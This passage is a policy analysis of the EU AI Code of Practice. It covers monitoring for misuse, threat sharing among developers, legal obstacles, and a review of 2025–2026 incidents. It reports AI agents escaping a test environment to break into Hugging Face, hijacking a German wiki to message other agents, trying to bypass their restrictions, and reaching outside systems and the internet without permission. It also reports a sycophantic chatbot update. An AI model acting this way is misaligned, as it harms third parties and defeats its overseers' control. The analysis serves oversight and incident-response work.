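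Hughes and colleagues took several precautions that a signatory could copy. They obtained ethics approval, did not try to identify anyone, processed the data on their own machines, and altered quotations so that readers could not search for the originals. They could not obtain consent from everyone on the forums, and many of the discussions had nothing to do with crime. A safety team may have to identify someone who is planning an attack, so it cannot follow all of these precautions. It should identify people only in specific cases, and keep that work separate from general monitoring.

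Platforms can also restrict access. Their terms often forbid automated collection, and a private chat group that an analyst enters under a false name is not an open source. The EU's Digital Services Act gives certain researchers access to public data on the largest platforms, but they must be independent of commercial interests, which excludes a model developer's own staff. The forum archive that Hughes and colleagues used is available to academic researchers under licence. A signatory that cannot collect this material itself could fund independent researchers to study it. This would also count as supporting scientific study of the model, one of the methods the Code lists. The researchers would need to remain free to publish their results and decide what data to share with the company.

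## Information shared between developers and with regulators

A user whose account is closed can open another with a competitor. Suppose a group uses a chatbot to plan break-ins at water companies, and the developer takes three weeks to notice and ban the group. The group moves to a second developer, which knows nothing about it and also takes three weeks. After five developers, the group has had 15 weeks of help. It would have had little more than three weeks if the first developer had warned the other four on the day of the ban and they had recognised the group when it arrived.

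An attacker who uses several models at once is even harder to detect, and both OpenAI and Google have described such operations. Suppose an attacker sends two suspicious requests to each of four developers, and each developer investigates only after flagging three. None of them would investigate, even though the eight requests would look alarming together.

### What developers could tell each other

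| Information | Example | What another developer could do with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account indicators | The group's email and internet addresses | Look for the same people among its own users | They are usually personal data, and the group can change them |
| Patterns of misuse | An attack plan split into questions about pumps, passwords and remote access | Search its logs for the same sequence | Engineers ask similar questions |
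| Weaknesses in safeguards | The jailbreak the group used | Test its own model and fix it | The jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks |
| Near misses | An AI agent reached a pump's controls before an operator stopped it | Check whether its own agents could do the same | The developer may be embarrassed to admit it |
| Incident reports | A water supply failed after an attack that involved the model | Revisit its risk assessment | Early reports are incomplete and legally sensitive |

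Account indicators are the quickest to use, but sharing them also spreads mistakes. If a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year for serious misuse and is wrong about 2% of them, 200 innocent people lose access to one service. If four other developers copied every ban, the same people would lose access to five. A recipient should therefore treat a shared indicator as a reason to look at an account, and make its own decision about a ban. Patterns and jailbreaks stay useful for longer, because a malicious group can change its email address in a minute but may need weeks to find another technique that works.

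Information about near misses is the easiest to lose. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates voluntary sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, where a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. The Forum argues that near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels, since too many compulsory reports could make the serious ones harder to spot. The concern is reasonable, but the Forum's members would have to comply with any wider reporting duty, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. Voluntary sharing also gives outsiders no way to tell what a company left out.

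### What the Code requires

The Code requires signatories to use much of this information if they receive it, but no measure requires them to send threat information to each other. Serious incident reports go to authorities, and the eleven methods listed for post-market monitoring don't include exchanges with competitors. The closest method is supporting scientific study with academia, civil society, regulators and independent researchers.

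The recital that anticipates information-sharing agreements with licensees and other businesses also mentions that sharing evaluation methods is efficient, and calls for developers, researchers and regulators to collaborate. An agreement between competitors fits the recital's purpose, but the recital does not require one.

The duties to use information are firmer. When a signatory lists possible systemic risks under Measure 2.1, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it, and other initiatives that the Office has endorsed for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. An industry forum would need the same endorsement to count as one of these initiatives. However, the measure separately covers relevant information about "similar models", including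 serious incidents and near misses, so a signatory can't disregard a warning just because it came from a competitor.

Whether a model counts as similar depends on the public and private information available to the signatory. An incident involving a similar model can prompt a Model Report update and, under Measure 1.3, can also be grounds for reassessing the signatory's whole Framework. This gives signatories a reason not to join sharing groups, since members will hear about more incidents and have to consider more updates than those that stay outside.

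The AI Office could fill part of the gap by using the serious incident reports it receives from signatories to warn the others. Measure 2.1 would oblige them to consider such a warning, but the Code does not require the Office to send one. The Office will also hear of few near misses, because signatories need to mention these mainly when they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident or have materially undermined a Model Report.

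### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers launched in July 2023, has the most developed information-sharing arrangement between companies. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given by the Forum's executive director to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, lists its six members as of June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta has not signed the Code. Of the 22 companies that have signed all or part of it, 17 are not Forum members, including Mistral AI and xAI.

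All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, along with details of possible attackers;
- "capabilities of concern", such as abilities relevant to CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

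The agreement may not fully cover a case like the group attacking water companies. If the group used a jailbreak, the agreement plainly covers it. But if the group instead opened ordinary paid accounts and disguised its questions, its account details would count as "threats" only on a generous reading. The examples also leave out harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, although the Forum's early briefings to members drew on OpenAI's threat reports, which cover influence operations.

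The agreement also limits recipients to using the information for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including better threat detection, model evaluations, incident response plans and training data that closes a known safety gap. A company could therefore train its model to resist a jailbreak that a competitor had reported, but could not use a competitor's finding about autonomous programming to build a better programming tool.

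The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols through the channel. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete" improvements across member firms.

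These are the Forum's own claims, and it gave no figures with them. Without helping attackers, it could publish the number of warnings, how quickly members tested them, and how often a jailbreak reported by one company worked on another's model. The agreement is good evidence that competitors can exchange this information, but without such figures there is only weak evidence of how much safer the exchange has made them.

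Published accounts disagree about whether Frontier Model Forum members work together against unauthorised distillation, which Meserole warns can copy a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing detection methods through the Forum from April 2026. According to an article in Just Security, an American law and policy site, fear of competition law keeps US companies from working together to stop it. Both accounts may be partly right if the companies exchange warning signs but avoid acting on them jointly. The blog is a weak source, though, and the disagreement shows that outsiders can verify little about this cooperation.

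The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced models. For the EU, this matters more than additional detail from its six existing members, because an attacker banned by all six could still move to a signatory outside the Forum.

### Government channels and sector centres

Many developers also have voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Meserole. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests advanced models, and published an assessment of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities in April 2026. Such exchanges can give a government early warning of what a model can do, but the AI Office does not automatically receive what a developer tells the US or UK government. Measure 7.7 also allows a signatory to remove material from its Model Report if national security law forbids disclosing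 it.

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) pass warnings between organisations in the same sector, such as energy or finance. Meserole recommends adding information about AI to these channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. This makes sense for an attack on water companies, which need the warning regardless of how the attacker wrote the code. The recommendation is less convincing for an AI agent that evades its developer's controls, because an ISAC has little reason to collect such cases before they affect its members.

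Other proposals would create new arrangements, but a signatory can't currently rely on any of them for its monitoring. Hersman (2026) argues for an AI "threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange to share threat intelligence about AI agents (Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed an open letter asking governments to share intelligence on cyber threats (The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026)).

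### Competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is separate from the AI Act's Article 101 on fines, prohibits competitors from coordinating their prices, output or choice of customers. Safety meetings could give them an opportunity to do so. Exchanging information can itself break the rule if it helps competitors predict each other's commercial decisions.

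A jailbreak or an attacker's internet address reveals very little about those decisions. Information about unreleased models is more sensitive. If a developer tells five competitors that its next model can find software flaws unaided, they learn about an upcoming product as well as a danger. Among the Forum's categories, "capabilities of concern" comes closest to commercially sensitive information. The developer could reduce the risk by describing the ability and the test that revealed it, and leaving out the launch date and commercial plans.

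Joint action is riskier than sharing information. There is little to object to if five developers receive the same warning about a group and each decides for itself whether to ban it, but an agreement by all five to refuse a particular customer looks much more like a boycott.

Most of the public argument has been about American law. In 2014 the US competition authorities stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical rather than about prices, customers or strategy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this statement a useful model for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but adds that it does not settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

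Developers disagree about whether they need more protection from competition law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for a waiver in its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, compared such requests to "moat digging", meaning that large companies would use a waiver to keep out challengers.

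Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. According to a summary from Schiff's office (2026), the bill would let companies share threat information and help each other with specified AI security risks, but price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. Companies would also have to notify the Department of Justice in writing before any coordinated action. A supporter quoted by Schiff's office (2026) argues that companies would then "lose the excuse for staying silent", which is probably the best argument for the bill, whether or not companies' fear of antitrust liability is justified. Senators have also tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

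None of this would bind the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules. A signatory that is unsure about an arrangement could ask the Commission for informal guidance, which it sometimes gives on new questions. Ferguson's concern about challengers also applies in Europe. If the largest developers exchange jailbreaks and smaller ones can't join, the smaller ones will have less safe models and a harder time justifying them to the AI Office. Open membership criteria would help with both problems, provided that new members can keep dangerous material secure.

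### Data protection, trade secrets and liability

Sharing account indicators usually means sharing personal data, so the sender and the recipient each need a legal basis under the GDPR. They can avoid most of this difficulty by exchanging the jailbreak or the pattern without the names. But the recipient then can't look for the same people, so if a group is planning an imminent attack, the companies may need to share identities and justify it case by case.

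Trade secrets are a more manageable obstacle. A competitor might work out from a detection method how a developer's safeguards operate, or learn something about the model. But a method shared under confidentiality terms normally keeps its legal protection, because EU law requires the owner to take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and such terms can be one of them. The Forum's list of permitted uses serves a similar purpose, but it is hard to enforce, since an engineer who has learned a competitor's technique can't forget it when working on another product. Developers will therefore probably share information about attacks more readily than information about their best defences.

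Sharing information can expose a developer to liability. A developer that wrongly identifies a customer as an attacker may face a claim from that customer. One that describes a weakness to competitors creates a record that it knew about the weakness, which a victim's lawyers could use if it was slow to act. The Code's recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing would not stop a court from considering the facts in the report. A developer can better protect itself by separating confirmed facts from suspicions and recording what it did next. Withholding information also has legal risks, particularly if the same attack succeeds again.

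### What the AI Office may do with the information

Developers may also hold back because they expect a regulator to use what they disclose against them. Article 78 of the AI Act addresses only part of this concern. It requires the Commission and others involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, particularly trade secrets and source code. Authorities must request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Code confirms that Article 78 applies to what signatories send to the AI Office.

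The article still allows authorities to exchange confidential information and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed on suitable protections. The AI Office could warn other developers about the technique used against the water companies without naming the developer that reported it, though they might guess because so few companies make the most advanced models. Journalists can also request Commission documents under EU transparency law. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

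Article 78 restricts the disclosure of information much more than its use. If a developer reports that its agent nearly shut down a pumping station, the AI Office must protect the developer's secrets, but it may still ask why the safeguards failed, open an investigation and eventually impose a fine. This is appropriate for serious incidents, which developers must report anyway. But it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against reporting near misses, and the Office needs those reports to learn about dangers before someone is hurt.

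The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a forum triggers reporting duties. The Code reduces this risk, because telling competitors about a near miss does not turn it into a serious incident. The AI Office could reduce it further by adapting the aviation system's protection for pilots and promising not to seek a fine solely because of a near miss that a developer reported promptly and in good faith. The promise should exclude deliberate or repeated failures, so that a company can't use a report to excuse a fault it has decided not to fix.

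### How banks exchange cyber warnings

Banks have exchanged cyber warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) since 1999. A bank that receives a malicious email can send the centre the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the attachment, so that other members can block both. A label on each warning shows how widely it may be shared, from only named individuals to the general public. The system works largely because the warnings are narrow, technical and immediately usable. Banks also have a reason to contribute, since they may later need warnings from other members.

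Legislation has helped companies share cyber threat information. A US law of 2015 protects companies that share it in the prescribed way from certain lawsuits and from competition law. It also requires them to remove irrelevant personal details and limits how regulators may use the information against them. Supporters quoted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) present the new AI bill as an extension of that law. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act expressly allows financial companies to exchange cyber threat information within trusted communities, as long as they respect confidentiality, data protection and competition rules.

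Model developers have already copied the narrow scope of the banks' centre and its rules on handling information. Other parts will transfer less easily. A bank can automatically block a known malicious file, but a developer has to test whether a competitor's jailbreak works on its own model. An attacker can also reword the jailbreak to avoid an exact match. The Forum has six members, while the banks' centre serves banks of very different sizes.

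The AI Act has no provision like the one for banks. Adding one would give developers a firmer basis for sharing information than a recital in a voluntary code, though they would still be subject to competition law. Financial companies must also notify their supervisors when they join a sharing arrangement. A similar rule would let the AI Office see which signatories receive warnings from others and which rely only on what they find themselves.

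## How known cases of misuse and failure came to light

Six incidents that became public between April 2025 and September 2026 show where developers got their first warnings. In four of them, users, a victim or independent researchers noticed the problem before the company did. Several began while a developer was testing or training a model, so it is disputed whether the duty to monitor released models covers them.

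### Two cases in released products

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service and concluded that a group was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed it was working for the Chinese state. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published a report on the case in November.

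Usage data should reveal this kind of misuse, because the attackers' instructions passed through Anthropic's servers. A victim might have noticed an intruder without learning that the intruder was using Claude. The ten days cover only the investigation, and the group may have been active for some time before Anthropic noticed.

Users' posts revealed that an April 2025 update had made ChatGPT too flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days of its release. Users were a good source because they could see the fault in ordinary conversations and nobody had a reason to hide it.

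### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models escaped from the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them with the test.

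Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes what happened next. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and its investigators came across Hugging Face passwords and keys.

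OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker only when they shared what they had found. OpenAI told the public the next day.

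OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to make the connection, but it had seen related behaviour much earlier:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cyber test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
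- On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response, but says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response.

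Slow detection therefore explains only part of the delay. OpenAI dates the first related attempt to 8 May. A team noticed such behaviour about 18 days later, and the company took another 55 days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The May activity came from different training runs, so nobody could have used it to predict this particular break-in. Still, more logging would not have helped much if the people who saw the warnings did not pass them to someone who could judge the risk.

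OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, and if so, OpenAI was monitoring customers' use more closely than its own tests. But Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, warns that detecting a problem in one record of a model's reasoning is different from raising a useful alert across millions of them. OpenAI's claim would be stronger if the company said how many harmless test runs the same safeguards would have flagged.

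### Three break-ins in old test records

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the OpenAI incident apparently prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs. A configuration error had left test environments that should have been closed connected to the internet.

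Anthropic's records already contained the evidence. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the faulty tests dated back to April, so some of the evidence may have gone unnoticed for around three months. There were three incidents in 140,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, which helps explain why nobody came across them by chance.

The case supports the Code's rule that serious incidents involving similar models can be grounds for updating a Model Report. Anthropic asked whether its own tests had ever reached real systems. A signatory that checked only whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face would have found nothing.

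### A German wiki and a software registry

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over DseWiki, a little-used German website for software developers, where they stored results and left messages for other agents. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Some agents also tried to bypass their own restrictions and exploit weaknesses in the site.

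OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, nearly four months after it began, and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued aims their developer did not intend. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but it remains unclear when OpenAI first learned of it. According to the same article, outside researchers found the takeover, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office.

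Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that monitoring public forums, a method already listed in Measure 3.5 of the Code, would have found this. The method fits, but its success would have depended on where OpenAI looked. An analyst who followed the big programming forums would probably never have opened a dormant German wiki. A search for pages where agents identified themselves as OpenAI systems would have been more likely to find it. The site's operator would also have been more likely to notice, because the edits averaged about 277 a day.

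OpenAI's records of its agents' outgoing traffic might have revealed the problem sooner than any web search. A company that knows which outside sites its test agents should visit can investigate visits to any others.

The second case that outsiders found concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the researchers accused the agents of trying to exploit a security flaw, among other things. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A complete account needs information from both sides, because outsiders can see what reached the registry, while OpenAI should be able to see what the agents were trying to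 do.

### The first signals compared

| Case | First signal | Who told whom | Time before the developer knew | On the market at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update, 2025 | Users' posts | Users told the public | Days | Yes |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic's own detection | Anthropic told victims and authorities, then the public | Unknown | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | The victim's own detection | Hugging Face told police and the public; OpenAI later told Hugging Face, the Commission and the public | 9 days from the first break-in | One of the two models |
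| Anthropic's three break-ins, 2026 | Review of old test records | Anthropic told the Commission, then the public | Up to about 3 months | Depends on the model |
| German wiki, 2026 | Outside researchers | Researchers told the public; OpenAI confirmed it | Unknown; confirmed after nearly 4 months | Unclear |
| RubyGems, 2026 | Outside researchers | Researchers told the public | Unknown; public after about 4 months | Unclear |

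The delays are not directly comparable. OpenAI has published the dates of both the break-in and its discovery in the Hugging Face case. In the wiki case, only the date of the public confirmation is certain, and the company knew before then.

### Whether monitoring after release covers them

GTG-1002 and the flattering update both involved products that people were already using, so they fall within post-market monitoring, which begins when a developer first offers a model on the EU market.

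Post-market monitoring covers only one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face case. It does not cover the internal research model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never meant to release. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe, so its developer has duties under the AI Act. OpenAI ran Sol in the test with fewer safeguards than customers get, but under the Code, versions with few safeguards are part of the same model. Sol's behaviour in the test is therefore relevant to the product's risk assessment.

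The same question arises for Anthropic's three break-ins. Anadolu Agency names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Post-market monitoring does not cover the internal model, and it covers the other two only if they were on the EU market when the tests ran. For the wiki and RubyGems incidents, nobody has publicly established which models the agents ran on.

As act legal explains, the incident-tracking duties in Commitment 9 of the Code apply across a model's entire lifecycle. A signatory therefore cannot leave a break-in out of its incident records merely because the model was still in testing.

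The Act itself may be narrower because of its research exemption. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face attack therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagrees, but cautions that future incidents may not be reportable. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to update the Act.

Küsters's reading is strongest for the research model and weaker for Sol, because the exemption concerns models that are not yet on the market. Oddly, it also means that if two agents took part in the same break-in, the developer could have to report on only one of them. In practice, a company that has to investigate one agent will learn about both.

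### The dispute over OpenAI's incident report

On 7 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but would not say when. It is disputed which incident the report concerned and whether OpenAI had to file it.

#### What the report was about

Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and The Next Web both say the incident report OpenAI sent to the EU was about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not the wiki incident. A Commission spokesman also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

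The wording may explain the conflict. In ABC Color's longer quotation, Regnier first says the Commission is aware of the wiki incident, then confirms that it has received "an incident report" from OpenAI, without naming the incident. He may have meant the wiki, or he may have been asked about the wiki and answered with the report on Hugging Face, and only the Commission or OpenAI can confirm which.

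If OpenAI reported the wiki event, which caused no proven harm, that suggests a cautious reading of its duty to report. If it reported only the Hugging Face event, it is reasonable to infer, as Euractiv does, that OpenAI may be applying a fairly narrow interpretation of "serious incident".

#### Whether the wiki was a serious incident

Under the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

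- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hennis argues that the wiki does not obviously fit any of these, which seems right on the published facts. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, for which the first report is due within five days. The attempts to exploit the site's weaknesses come closest to this category, but there is no public evidence that they achieved anything serious. The Hugging Face attack fits much better because the agents took private code and gained control of parts of the company's systems.

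The Commission has given companies little help in deciding whether to report borderline incidents. Its draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems and explicitly excludes incidents involving systemic-risk models (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has published a reporting template for those incidents, but a template mainly helps companies that have already decided to report.

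The wiki looks more like a near miss, or perhaps a sign of a dangerous tendency. Under the Code, either can require a signatory to reconsider its risk assessment and send the AI Office an updated Model Report, but neither by itself requires a serious incident report. OpenAI could therefore have been right not to file an incident report. If its released models were likely to behave in the same way, however, it could still have had to explain to the AI Office what the behaviour meant for them.

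#### Whether the report was on time

The 2-day and 15-day reporting deadlines come from the Code and start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes. Fortune (2026) wrongly attributes them to Article 55.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the link on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public, so OpenAI must have given some notice by 21 July. The public cannot tell whether that notice contained what a formal report needs. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews, reports that the AI Office later sent formal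 requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

If the wiki was not a serious incident, no reporting deadline clearly applied. If it was, a deadline of five or even fifteen days could have passed before the public confirmation, because the company's leaders had known for weeks. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also puts no pressure on a company that has failed to notice one. That pressure has to come from the duty to have adequate processes for tracking incidents.

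### What six cases can support

Outsiders discovered four of the six incidents, but the sample is too incomplete to show what share of incidents developers miss. It omits misuse that companies stopped and never described, and including those cases would make their own monitoring look better. It also omits incidents that nobody has found. Some known incidents are missing too, since Bot Mutiny also mentions access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme.

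Who publishes a case also affects which information source appears effective. Anthropic published GTG-1002, which its own team had detected, while outside researchers publish cases that a company missed or did not disclose.

Companies also influence what independent reviewers see. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but according to Fortune, OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May and June. The public knows about those warnings because OpenAI described them in its own report, but another company might have left them out.

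A single case can still disprove a general claim. After the Hugging Face case, a signatory cannot assume that holding the logs means it would quickly notice an attack by its own agents. The wiki case shows that a lack of internal alerts is not good evidence that agents have stayed within their intended environment. Anthropic's review also shows that old records can be worth keeping and searching again, at least those from a company's own tests, which usually contain far less personal data than customers' chats.

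The cases suggest two inexpensive improvements. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so a well-publicised emergency contact for victims might have saved several days. A signatory could also put one person in charge of comparing alerts from different teams, because the three early warnings at OpenAI looked less alarming separately than together.

When the AI Office examines an incident, it could ask when the first trace entered the company's records, when an employee first noticed it, and when the people responsible for systemic risk heard about it. A long gap between the first two dates suggests that the company needs better detection or another source. A long gap between the last two, as at OpenAI, means that the company had the information and failed to use it.
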